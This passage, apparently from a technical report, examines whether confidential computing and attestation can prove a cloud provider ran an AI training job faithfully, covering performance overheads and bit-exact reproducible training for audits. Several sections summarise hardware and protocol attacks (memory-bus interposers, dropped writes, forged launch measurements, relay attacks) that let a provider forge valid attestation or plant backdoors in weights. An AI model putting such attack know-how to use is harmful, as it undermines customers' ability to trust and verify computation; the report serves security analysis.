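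### What a valid report leaves open

The job in this example might take several thousand training steps, but the report describes the machine before the first of them. The customer infers that if the right program started, and nobody outside could alter its memory, then the program presumably carried on as written. This inference depends mainly on isolation, and the report can only show that isolation was switched on. Kostal and colleagues state that a composite result reflects the machine's security only at the moment the evidence was collected. The customer can request new reports during the run, which would show if the machine had restarted with other software, but they don't check the training steps between reports.

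The inference also fails if the chip computes wrongly. Attestation checks the software, not the arithmetic, so the faulty machines that Ma and colleagues studied could still have produced valid reports if they had supported attestation.

A matching hash also doesn't show that the code is correct. A compiler with a bug like the one in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem would have the same hash every time, and so would a customer's script that contained a mistake.

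Checkpoints saved during the run are a less obvious gap, because the customer cannot hash them in advance. If the machine crashes, the script loads the latest one from the provider's disk. The virtual machine should therefore sign each checkpoint before saving it, using a key that survives the restart. The provider could still return a genuine checkpoint from an earlier step, so the script should also record its progress where the provider can't change it.

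A measurement is also of little use if nobody can find out which software it represents. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source code and get exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. The customer, or an expert they trust, can then read the code behind the measurement. CENSUS tried to do this for the parts of Google's confidential virtual machine, with mixed results.

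| Component | What CENSUS found in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Intel's quoting enclave | Rebuilt from source, with the same hash |
| Intel's TDX module | No official way to rebuild it and check its hash |
| Google's virtual firmware | A Google tool reproduces the measurement, but Google does not publish the source |
| The customer's kernel bundle | CENSUS predicted its measurement exactly |

Rebuilding can go wrong for mundane reasons. For example, Intel's build script reused an old build environment if it found one on the computer, which could change the result.

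For Google's firmware, a match shows that the machine runs the file Google released, but the customer has to trust Google about what the file does. A customer who has a reference value from another source can still detect whether Google has given them a different version, because the measurement would change. NVIDIA's reference values allow a similar check of the GPU's firmware.

Attestation depends on a root of trust, a component and key that it assumes are honest but cannot prove are honest. Here that means trusting Intel and NVIDIA. CENSUS notes that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's reports, so it could sign a false report that would pass every check. CENSUS describes this as unlikely. A customer who mainly worries about the cloud provider is still better off trusting Intel and NVIDIA than Google, but because Google's firmware is closed, the customer still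 has to trust Google to some extent.

### What confidential training costs

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but the company's published benchmarks behind that figure are for inference. Training on several GPUs slows down more because the GPUs exchange far more data and have to encrypt it.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) report the most direct measurements in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They trained models on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, changing only whether confidential mode was on.

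| Training run on eight B200s | Normal step | Confidential step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Same model, 8-bit (FP8) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. With a 13% slowdown, a 30-day run would take about 34 days. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the extra time to encrypted traffic between the GPUs, since the arithmetic ran at normal speed. They recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training because 8-bit arithmetic, though it normally shortens the computation, doesn't speed up the encrypted traffic.

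These figures cover three set-ups on a single machine, and both authors work at Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. Their comparison is fair, though, and they report inference slowdowns of 30% to 40% with badly configured software, even though this reflects poorly on the product. They did not measure how long attestation and start-up take. In confidential mode, NVIDIA also disables detailed GPU profiling and timing because these could leak information, a drawback for researchers that step times don't reflect.

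Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), an academic group, found far larger slowdowns in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. With four GPUs, training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, an older language model. NVIDIA had not released a driver for encrypted multi-GPU training, so the team wrote its own encryption code to imitate one. On a single GPU, the imitation came within 16% of a real H100 in confidential mode.

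Their analysis explains where the time goes. With n GPUs arranged in a ring, each exchange of gradients takes 2(n − 1) rounds. In each round, every GPU encrypts and authenticates what it sends, and does the reverse for what it receives. If one training step involves k exchanges, each GPU performs

4k(n − 1)

of these operations. GPT-2-XL had 142 exchanges per step, which makes 1,704 operations with four GPUs. Collecting the gradients into larger packets reduced the number of exchanges, and the slowdown for GPT-2-XL fell from 41.6 times to about 3.

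The difference from the Blackwell results is probably due mostly to how the data was encrypted. Lee and colleagues encrypted in software, while the B200s used NVIDIA's built-in link encryption, which reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by only about 10% to 18%. GPT-2-XL was also an unfavourable case, because each GPU processed one example at a time and so did little computing between exchanges. For a customer choosing hardware today, 10% to 25% on eight Blackwell GPUs is the better estimate of the overhead. The academic result still shows that software tuned for ordinary training can perform very badly when every message must be encrypted.

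### How many GPUs and how many machines

Hopper GPUs have two confidential modes. One protects a single GPU. The other, called Protected PCIe, puts eight GPUs and the four switches between them into one confidential virtual machine. To keep this mode fast, NVIDIA removed the encryption from NVLink. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that this lets someone with physical access compromise the traffic, although equipment for reading NVLink may be hard to obtain. A cloud provider has physical access, so this weakness matters more when the suspect is the provider than when it is an outside hacker. The slowdowns that Lee and colleagues measured don't apply to this mode, because it skips the encryption that caused them.

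Blackwell encrypts NVLink, and NVIDIA supports confidential training on up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs in one machine. Training across machines is harder. Large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks it. Data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. In their tests, the encrypted path between CPU and GPU carried about 10 gigabytes per second. A model with 8 billion weights has 16 gigabytes of gradients at 16 bits each, so one GPU would need about 1.6 seconds just to send them to its CPU. Eight GPUs could share the load, but the same data also has to cross the network and enter the GPUs at the other end. Asad and Grunseid did not test training across machines.

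NVIDIA says its newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, protects a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as a single unit. Nertney and Gilson also announced a way to attest confidential jobs that run across several machines. Both claims come from NVIDIA, and neither comes with measurements of the effect on training performance. NVIDIA names eleven cloud companies that are adopting its confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave but not Google or Amazon. The list may not be complete, since Google already rents out confidential H100s.

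Customers can rent only some of the configurations that the chips support. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists only two confidential machine types with GPUs, and each has one GPU.

| Generation | Within one machine or rack | Across machines | Confidential machines on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Eight GPUs, NVLink unencrypted | Traffic has to pass through the processors | One H100 |
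| Blackwell | Eight GPUs, NVLink encrypted | Traffic has to pass through the processors | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Vera Rubin | 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA | Announced by NVIDIA | None listed |

Google does not support joining these machines into clusters. It also does not allow TPUs in confidential virtual machines, although Google and Amazon have their own roots of trust for the hardware they design. A researcher can follow the whole procedure on Google Cloud today to fine-tune a model on one GPU, but a developer who needs thousands of accelerators there has to train outside a TEE.

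## When a valid attestation is false

In the fine-tuning example, the customer's key broker hands over the key to the dataset as soon as the machine's reports pass every check. The customer reasons that because the signature verifies, the machine must be as the report describes. That follows only if four other things are true:

- nobody outside the hardware holds the signing key
- the processor always reads the latest values from its protected memory
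- the machine really did set up its protections when it started
- the customer's connection ends at the machine that produced the report

Since October 2025, researchers have shown how each of these can fail while the customer's checks still pass.

### A stolen signing key

In *Poster*, a summary of the TEE.fail attack they published in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe extracting a processor's Intel-certified key from a server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They used an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module, to record the traffic between them.

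The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same value at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the traffic can therefore learn to recognise values without breaking the cipher. Intel's earlier chips for PCs didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel changed the design to protect up to a terabyte.

With the stolen key, the team could sign any report for any machine, including one with no protection. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The attacker needs physical access to one server and control of its operating system. The equipment costs less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

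On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted only a signing key that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, not AMD's own attestation key. But the virtual machine in the fine-tuning example signs the finished weights with a key of that sort, so a provider that obtained it could sign other weights.

### Memory that is out of date

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents an interposer that drops selected writes to memory. The processor then reads the old value, which decrypts correctly because it was once genuine. Intel and AMD server chips encrypt memory but do not check its freshness, meaning whether it is current.

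Suppose a training script moves its counter from batch 500 to batch 501, but the write is lost. The script could read 500 again and repeat a batch, and the encryption would not detect the lost write. The team targeted more valuable data than a counter. On Intel machines, it interfered with the records that control which memory a virtual machine can reach.

One attack was to switch another customer's virtual machine into debugging mode, copy its memory and restore everything, leaving its attestation unchanged. The other was to start a virtual machine with a backdoor and replace its launch measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed a report containing the false measurement. Intel offers an optional, stronger form of memory protection that blocks the switch to debugging mode but not the false measurement. The false measurement is worse for a customer who wants a faithful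 run, because the provider could run an altered training program with an attestation for the correct one.

The attacker needs control of the host's software, including its BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer), and one brief visit to install the device. After that, the attack runs entirely in software. The parts cost $159. TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down, which an alert operator might notice, but DDRop's lets it run at full speed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that earlier attacks on fully updated Intel TDX machines could only read data, whereas DDRop can also tamper with it. The team also interfered with protected virtual machines on AMD hardware, but demonstrated the forged reports only on Intel's.

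### Protections missing from the start

SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to Intel's TDX, relies on a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. A security processor on the chip fills in the table when the server starts. XCA's *Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, describes an attack in which start-up appears to succeed but leaves critical memory protections unset.

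The team describes the attack as software-only, which is slightly misleading. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attacker must control the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) and the BIOS, and also needs a plug-in device such as a graphics card. But the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the memory modules, and a company that rents out GPUs already has graphics cards.

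In one test, the team turned on debugging for a virtual machine configured to forbid it, and could then read and change the machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software. The team tested only one processor, a Zen 5. It thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be affected, but couldn't test them because it had no way to change the BIOS on those machines.

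A provider may be able to interfere with start-up without exploiting a flaw in the chip. The host gives each virtual machine a set of configuration tables, which can contain code that the customer's kernel will run. The Ritual engineer points out that Google publishes no signed reference values for these tables, so customers have nothing from Google to compare them with. The engineer thinks Google could use the tables to insert a backdoor.

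### A report from a different machine

Customers usually send their data over TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary websites. In attested TLS, the machine also proves what it is running. Some versions send the attestation report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys.

Attestation can fail even if every chip works perfectly. In a relay attack, the customer connects to a dishonest machine, which passes on a report from an honest one. The customer finds nothing wrong with the report and encrypts the dataset for the dishonest machine. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden analysed seven ways of tying a report to a connection during the handshake and proved with an automated tool that none of them prevents this attack (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*).

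Some of the seven put a random number from the customer into the report, and others put in the server's public key. Sardar and colleagues argue that a secret shared only by the two ends of the connection is necessary, and neither value is such a secret. The attacker they describe needs no physical access but does need the private key that the honest virtual machine uses for its connections. That key could leak, or a faulty random number generator could make it predictable.

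SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported in July that the problem affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product of the German company Edgeless Systems. The confidential-computing company Anjuna replied that the researchers had broken one design of the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna's reply seems right, even though the company has a product to defend. Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake, when the report can depend on the connection's secrets. One affected company, Privasys, made that change in September 2026.

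The test server CENSUS built on Google Cloud used a similar combination, but did so before the connection opened, so the proof does not directly apply to it. Anyone who stole its certificate's private key could still have posed as the server.

| Failure | What the attacker needs | Hardware | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Access to a server's memory slot, control of its operating system | Intel Xeon (4th and 5th generation) and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | None for existing chips |
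| DDRop | One brief visit, control of the host's software and BIOS | Intel and AMD confidential servers with DDR5 memory | Intel's stronger memory protection blocks part of it |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, a plug-in device | AMD Zen 5; possibly Zen 3 and 4 | Firmware updates from AMD |
| Relay | A place on the connection, the honest machine's connection key | Any, since the fault is in the protocol | Attest after the handshake |

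### Why the GPU's report fails too

These attacks don't compromise the GPU's own signing key, but a provider that can forge the processor's report can use a valid GPU report from another computer. This works because only the driver links a GPU to the customer's virtual machine, and only the processor's report attests to the driver.

Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They did so while running two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection.

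In the fine-tuning example, the customer could catch ten of the listed changes. Nine of those checks relied on the processor's report, either directly or because the report authenticated the script or key involved. The tenth was the check on the GPU's firmware, and a borrowed GPU would pass it. If a forged report was accepted, the key broker would release the dataset to a machine that could train on it in any way.

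### Attacks that the chipmakers exclude

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD took the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. CyberInsider reports that the researchers notified Intel, AMD and NVIDIA between April and August 2025, and that all three acknowledged the attack. NVIDIA can't fix Intel's memory encryption, but a stronger link between a GPU and its virtual machine would make borrowed attestation reports harder to use.

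Intel (2025) said in reply to two earlier interposer attacks that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It therefore didn't plan to list those attacks as vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue. TEE.fail has no entry there either, so a customer who relies on such lists to decide which machines are safe would not find the attack. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change the encryption in current processors, which means an update can't fix the problem.

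AMD treated Mior differently because the attack falls within its threat model, which assumes that the BIOS may be hostile. The Hacker News dates AMD's firmware fix to 12 August 2026 and reports that AMD planned to send server makers a further update in December. Cloud machines may therefore run without the full fix for some time. Customers can partly protect themselves by refusing reports signed with keys for older firmware versions, because AMD derives the signing key partly from the version of the chip's firmware.

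A vendor may still fix an attack that it considers out of scope. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), AMD released updates for an attack that needed physical access, while noting that its threat model excluded such attacks.

The chipmakers' position fairly describes what the chips can do. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that encrypted memory protects against passive physical attacks, such as reading a module after removing it from the server. The chips' protection does not cover active tampering with a running machine. Companies that build services on the chips are partly to blame for the confusion. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article from October 2025, describes exaggerated promises by large and small users of the technology.

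For a customer who rents machines, however, the exclusion covers the main suspect, the cloud provider. The provider owns the building, employs the technicians, installs the BIOS and runs the hypervisor, so it has everything that TEE.fail and DDRop require. As a result, Chuang and colleagues write, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

Attestation still reduces the number of people the customer has to trust. If the virtual machine is confidential and the firmware is current, taking over the host's software is no longer enough to read or change the customer's memory. An administrator or remote intruder would also need somebody to open the server, or another flaw like Mior. This helps considerably against an intruder or a lone administrator, but much less against a decision by the provider's management.

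Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's attestation before leaving for Apple in 2025, has defended the technology on more modest grounds. The Ritual engineer quotes her as saying that treating the host as wholly untrusted is a bad threat model. In her view, confidential computing exists to make forced disclosure of customer data too expensive. She added that a single whistleblower could destroy a provider's business.

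### How hard the attacks would be in a real data centre

Defenders of attestation argue that a provider would need insiders at many machines and couldn't keep the operation secret. For a run on 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each, the parts for a DDRop device in every server would cost about $159,000, which is little for a large provider. Installing all the devices without anyone talking would be much harder.

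But the provider may not need to compromise all 1,000 servers. The servers usually combine their gradients at every step, so a single dishonest server can affect the weights on all of them, and a small change may be enough to insert a backdoor. With TEE.fail, a provider can also use one stolen key to sign reports for any number of machines. The customer can make this harder by keeping a list of approved processors and refusing two machines that report the same identity. Using many servers therefore protects the customer well against a provider that wants to skip most of the training, but less well against one that wants to change a little of it.

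Guarded sites keep outsiders away from the memory slots. The Ritual engineer lists armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, and argues that an interposer attack would involve so many people that it would leave a trace. This argument is persuasive for attacks by a rogue technician, and for attacks that use equipment like TEE.fail's. DDRop weakens it somewhat, because its device is small and needs only one visit. De Meulemeester and colleagues also note that someone could plant the device, or a modified memory module, before the server reaches the building.

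The guards also work for the provider, so the customer still has to trust that the provider doesn't want to cheat. Rezabek and colleagues openly assume this, arguing that the damage to the provider's reputation and future revenue would far outweigh any gain. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, adds that the customer of a large cloud has a contract and can go to court. These are sensible commercial reasons to trust Google or Amazon, but they would apply almost as well if the machines had no attestation.

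They are also weaker when a government is involved. The Ritual engineer notes that in 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which are demands for records that can forbid the recipient to tell the customer. Such a demand mainly threatens confidentiality. A government that wanted to alter a training run would need more than a request for records.

### Tying a report to a place

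An attestation report normally identifies the software a server is running but not where the server is. The Ritual engineer gives the example of the virtual firmware that Google publishes. Anyone can run it on an Intel server in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre. If the server's owner has also extracted its key, they can put anything they want in the report.

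Rezabek and colleagues developed a way to add the location by combining the processor's report with a second report from a TPM, a security chip that records what the host has started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM. Some measurements appear in both reports, which helps the customer detect when the two came from different machines. The team built a working version on Intel servers rented from Google.

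Intel has proposed a simpler scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The provider signs a statement that a particular processor belongs to its fleet, and the customer checks that the same processor's identity appears in the attestation report. A key stolen from a server in a basement would be useless, because no provider has endorsed that server. If the provider suspects that someone has stolen a key from one of its own machines, it can reset the processor to give it a new identity, which invalidates the old endorsement.

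Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) compare Intel's scheme with the TPM method in *Mind the Gap*. Intel's scheme is easier to adopt but gives no evidence about the hypervisor. The TPM method can check the hypervisor too, but it takes more work to integrate. They think Intel's scheme may be enough in a conventional cloud, where one company owns the machines and runs the host software.

Customers can't yet count on having either. When the Ritual engineer compared the large clouds, Intel had not released the tools for its scheme. Microsoft's Azure already signed a statement that a confidential virtual machine was running in its cloud. Amazon signed one for its Nitro system, which doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's TEEs do. Google didn't sign one for its ordinary confidential virtual machines, although it does sign the tokens for Confidential Space.

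Location checks are most useful when the customer trusts a large provider but deals with it through a reseller or a smaller firm. They can show that the machine belongs to the large provider and isn't being run from someone's home. They don't protect against the large provider itself, because it signs the statement about its own machines. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a colluding operator that removes an endorsed server from the building. The server would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory.

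Independent checks by outsiders would make this harder. In Proof of Cloud, a project run by several blockchain companies, people check that particular processors are under a particular provider's control. The Ritual engineer doubts that checking processors one by one can scale to large fleets, and the project's plan for continuous monitoring was not yet in operation. Other groups are designing chips in which probing would tend to destroy the keys, but these are years away. For now, a customer who suspects the provider needs evidence that does not depend on the provider's hardware, such as the result of repeating part of the training somewhere else.

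## Why the same training run can give different weights, and how to make it repeat exactly

A customer who repeats part of a training run on another machine needs to know how closely the two results should agree. The final weights often differ even if both machines run the training correctly from the same checkpoint, with the same code and data. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software version and random seed and turning on PyTorch's deterministic settings. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but weights from different types drifted further apart as training went on.

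### Three grades of reproducibility

Training runs can be reproducible to different degrees. The loosest standard is statistical similarity, where two runs end with close but unequal weights and about the same benchmark scores. A stricter standard requires the same bits each time a run is repeated on the same hardware with the same software. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) calls this determinism, and most machine-learning frameworks have a setting for it. An even stricter standard requires the same bits on different hardware, such as two models of GPU, or a GPU and an ordinary processor.

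| Grade | What the checker needs | What a match shows | What a mismatch shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bits on the same hardware | The same type and arrangement of chips, and the same software | The record is exactly what the ordered steps give on that hardware | The provider departed from the order, a chip failed, or the two set-ups differed |
| Same bits across hardware | Any supported machine | The record is exactly what the ordered steps give | The provider departed from the order, or one of the machines is faulty |
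| Statistically similar | A tolerance | Any deviation was too small to exceed the tolerance | The difference is larger than honest hardware should produce, if the tolerance is right |

The two sides can compare 32-byte hashes instead of the weights themselves only if their weights agree exactly, because any difference changes the hash. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that an earlier method based on comparing weights would have to store 2.78 gigabytes for every training step of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

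Results that match across different types of hardware are much more useful to a customer who distrusts the provider than results that match only on the same type. The customer can then replay training steps on a machine in its own office or at a competing cloud company. Otherwise, it has to find the same chips again, possibly from the same provider.

"The same hardware" also means the same number of chips, sharing the work in the same way. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that repeated runs of an 8-billion-weight model on two GPUs matched bit for bit. When they split the model across four GPUs instead, some of its next-word predictions changed before training had begun. With 4-bit numbers, 18 times as many predictions changed as with 16-bit numbers. A checker with one machine therefore can't exactly replay a step that ran on a thousand GPUs unless the training software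 was designed to allow it.

### Why the order of addition matters

Most numbers in training are floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 16-bit format FP16 has 11 significant binary digits and holds numbers up to 65,504. Near that limit, the numbers it can represent are 32 apart.

Take a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1. Adding a and b first gives

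(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

Adding b and c first should give −65503, but FP16 has no such number, so the computer rounds to the nearest one it has, −65504. Then

a + (b + c) = 65504 − 65504 = 0

Both computers followed the rounding rules. A training step contains an enormous number of such sums, usually with far smaller errors. Each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so the errors carry forward.

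### Where the differences come from

A kernel, the program that carries out one operation on a GPU, splits a long sum among thousands of threads. *DASH* (2026) describes how this affects attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. When fast attention kernels compute gradients, they let each group of threads add its share to the total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition then depends on timing, so even one GPU can give different bits on two runs. Some software also times several kernels at the start and keeps the fastest, so a repeat run may use a different one.

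Donaghy and colleagues list smaller differences between chips. A chip can compute a × b + c with one instruction that rounds once, or with two that each round. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. An ordinary processor computes an average by dividing, but NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal, which can change the last bit.

Matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores, do most of the arithmetic in training. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how they add. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a GPU multiplies the entries of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by those of (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) and adds the four products. The exact answer is 0.002. They report that an L40S returned 0 and an A100 returned 0.0020.

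Their later experiments explain how this can happen. The matrix unit aligns all the products with the largest one and cuts off any bits that don't fit. In NVIDIA's Ampere generation, with 65,504 as the largest product, the unit keeps only multiples of about 0.00195, so each 0.001 becomes zero. The newer Hopper generation keeps one more bit, which allows multiples of about 0.00098, so the two small products add up to 0.00195, or 0.0020 after rounding. But the A100 is an Ampere chip, and Badash and colleagues found that the L40S's generation, Lovelace, adds the same way. By their rules, both GPUs in the example should return 0 and a Hopper GPU should return 0.0020, so the paper may name the wrong chip.

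GPUs that train one model on different examples also have to add up their gradients, usually with NVIDIA's NCCL library. NCCL sets the order of addition based on message size, the number of GPUs and the network. When Donaghy and colleagues added the same gradients on a single device, their result was within about one part in 100 billion of NCCL's, but not bit-for-bit identical.

Random numbers and data order can cause much larger differences than rounding. The same seed produces different random numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, and on an NVIDIA GPU the numbers can also depend on how the software divides the work. Ordinary data loaders often change the contents of each batch when the number of GPUs changes. The customer can fix both problems in the training code. Donaghy and colleagues compute each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, and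 they put the whole dataset in one fixed order before dividing it among the GPUs.

### Repeating a run on the same hardware

Getting the same bits on the same hardware mostly requires choosing the right kernels and settings. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured the overhead this adds. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, using deterministic attention, fixed algorithms for multiplying matrices and a fixed order for combining gradients.

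| Length of each text, in tokens | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time was spent on attention, so the slowdown grows with the length of the text. *DASH* reports that the deterministic mode of one widely used attention kernel can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. The paper's scheduling method made the deterministic gradient calculation up to 1.28 times as fast.

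In these runs, each GPU worked on different examples. Large models often also use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several GPUs that then add up their partial results. For messages above 128 megabytes, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found only two deterministic settings for this exchange, which reduced bandwidth by 64% and 89%. They didn't measure the effect on a whole training run. In one passage they estimate that the faster setting could make each step take 6–10% longer, and in another they call the effect "likely small in practice". They propose writing a special kernel to avoid the loss.

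They also apply the 1.6–8.2% range to a model with 405 billion weights, a large extrapolation from eight GPUs. But other evidence suggests that determinism is practical at scale. Rhyner and colleagues list a reported overhead of 2% for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end.

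Determinism also helps to find faulty chips, as in the study by Ma and colleagues, because any difference from a healthy machine's results then points to a fault.

### Fixing the order of every sum

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, built a library called RepOps (reproducible operators) for settling disputes between providers who return different results. Each entry of a matrix product C = AB is a sum,

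Cᵢⱼ = Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ + … + AᵢₖBₖⱼ

RepOps calculates different entries in parallel but always adds the terms of each entry from left to right. The entries don't depend on one another, so the GPU can finish them in any order. The library also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential, which different chips may calculate differently.

The 2025 version ran on a single GPU with 32-bit numbers. On an A100, training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer than with PyTorch. On a T4, an older and smaller GPU, it took 374% longer. DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, took 312% longer on the A100, because small matrices have fewer entries to calculate in parallel. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the slowdown on large matrix products, with under 30% in the introduction and 60–70% for one GPU in the tests.

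Those comparisons favor RepOps because developers normally train large models with 16-bit or smaller numbers on the much faster matrix units. Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the same company, Gensyn, have since tested a newer version under more realistic conditions. They trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s rented from Google Cloud. The GPUs combined their gradients in a fixed order, so one machine can replay a step by computing each GPU's share in turn. That machine can be an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor.

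Engineering problems forced the team to restart the run several times. Each time, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and checked that the hashes of the repeated steps matched the originals. This is evidence that exact repetition can work on rented machines over several weeks, although only the team itself checked the hashes.

Even without hashing, training this way was 5.2 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on 48 GPUs and 6.8 times slower on eight. Hashing the weights, gradients and other data added about 6 seconds to each step, or 21% of the running time on 48 GPUs. The whole run took 27.8 days of training, compared with about four at the speed the team measured for PyTorch on the same machines.

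With 16-bit numbers, RepOps would have been even slower, about 12 times slower than PyTorch on eight GPUs. The team therefore did most of the matrix multiplication with 8-bit integers, which the GPU multiplies and adds without rounding. This made the model worse, with a final loss about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit PyTorch version trained on the same data in the same order.

### Logging the rounding decisions

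Srivastava and colleagues let the order of addition vary and try to remove the effects afterwards. The provider and the auditor both calculate in 64-bit numbers and round the output of each layer to 32 bits. Their results usually differ only in the last few of the extra digits, so rounding normally makes them identical.

Rounding fails when a result lies almost halfway between two allowed values. Suppose the allowed values are whole numbers, and the provider's GPU gets 2.4999 where the auditor's gets 2.5001. The provider rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3. To prevent this, the provider logs that it rounded down, and the auditor then rounds down to 2 as well.

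The provider records a rounding direction only for values fairly close to a halfway point and writes "ignore" for the rest, because copying every direction could introduce errors. If the provider gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, both round to 3 without any help. But the provider rounded down, and an auditor who also rounded down would get 2.

The method gave identical weights for every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti. The team trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. With the method, training took the provider 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the audit 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

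The log has an entry for every number that a layer outputs. After compression, it came to 18–20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 91–96 megabytes for ResNet-50. The auditor used almost none of it, making at most about 25 corrections per step, but nobody could tell in advance which entries it would need. The GPT-2 batches held only 512 tokens each. If the log grows in proportion to batch size, a batch of 4 million tokens would need roughly 150 gigabytes per step, even for this small model.

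Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the differences between GPUs will stay within the extra digits. They also point out that developers now train in low precision to save memory and time, which makes a method that depends on high precision unattractive. Both criticisms seem fair. In the same passage, they say the GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion weights, about 13 times the real number, which makes the logs seem smaller relative to the model than they are.

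A dishonest provider could also write false directions in the log. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the provider little power, because the auditor follows the log only for values near a halfway point and still uses the right data and settings. The provider could choose among many slightly different models but couldn't add a backdoor of its own design. The researchers leave a full analysis of this attack to future work, along with training on several GPUs at once.

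### Imitating the GPU on another processor

With Hawkeye, the system that Badash and colleagues built, the provider keeps its usual kernels and the checker imitates the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. This costs the provider almost nothing, but the checker has to know exactly how the matrix unit adds. Badash and colleagues worked this out by giving the chips carefully chosen numbers:

- To find the order of addition, they chose a group of very large products that cancel out and made all the others tiny. If the chip adds that group separately, the large numbers cancel before they meet the tiny ones, and the answer is the same as if the group had been zero. Otherwise the tiny numbers are lost.
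- To find the precision, they added 1, −1 and a small power of two, and reduced the small number until it disappeared. On Ampere GPUs, 2⁻²⁴ survived and 2⁻²⁵ didn't.
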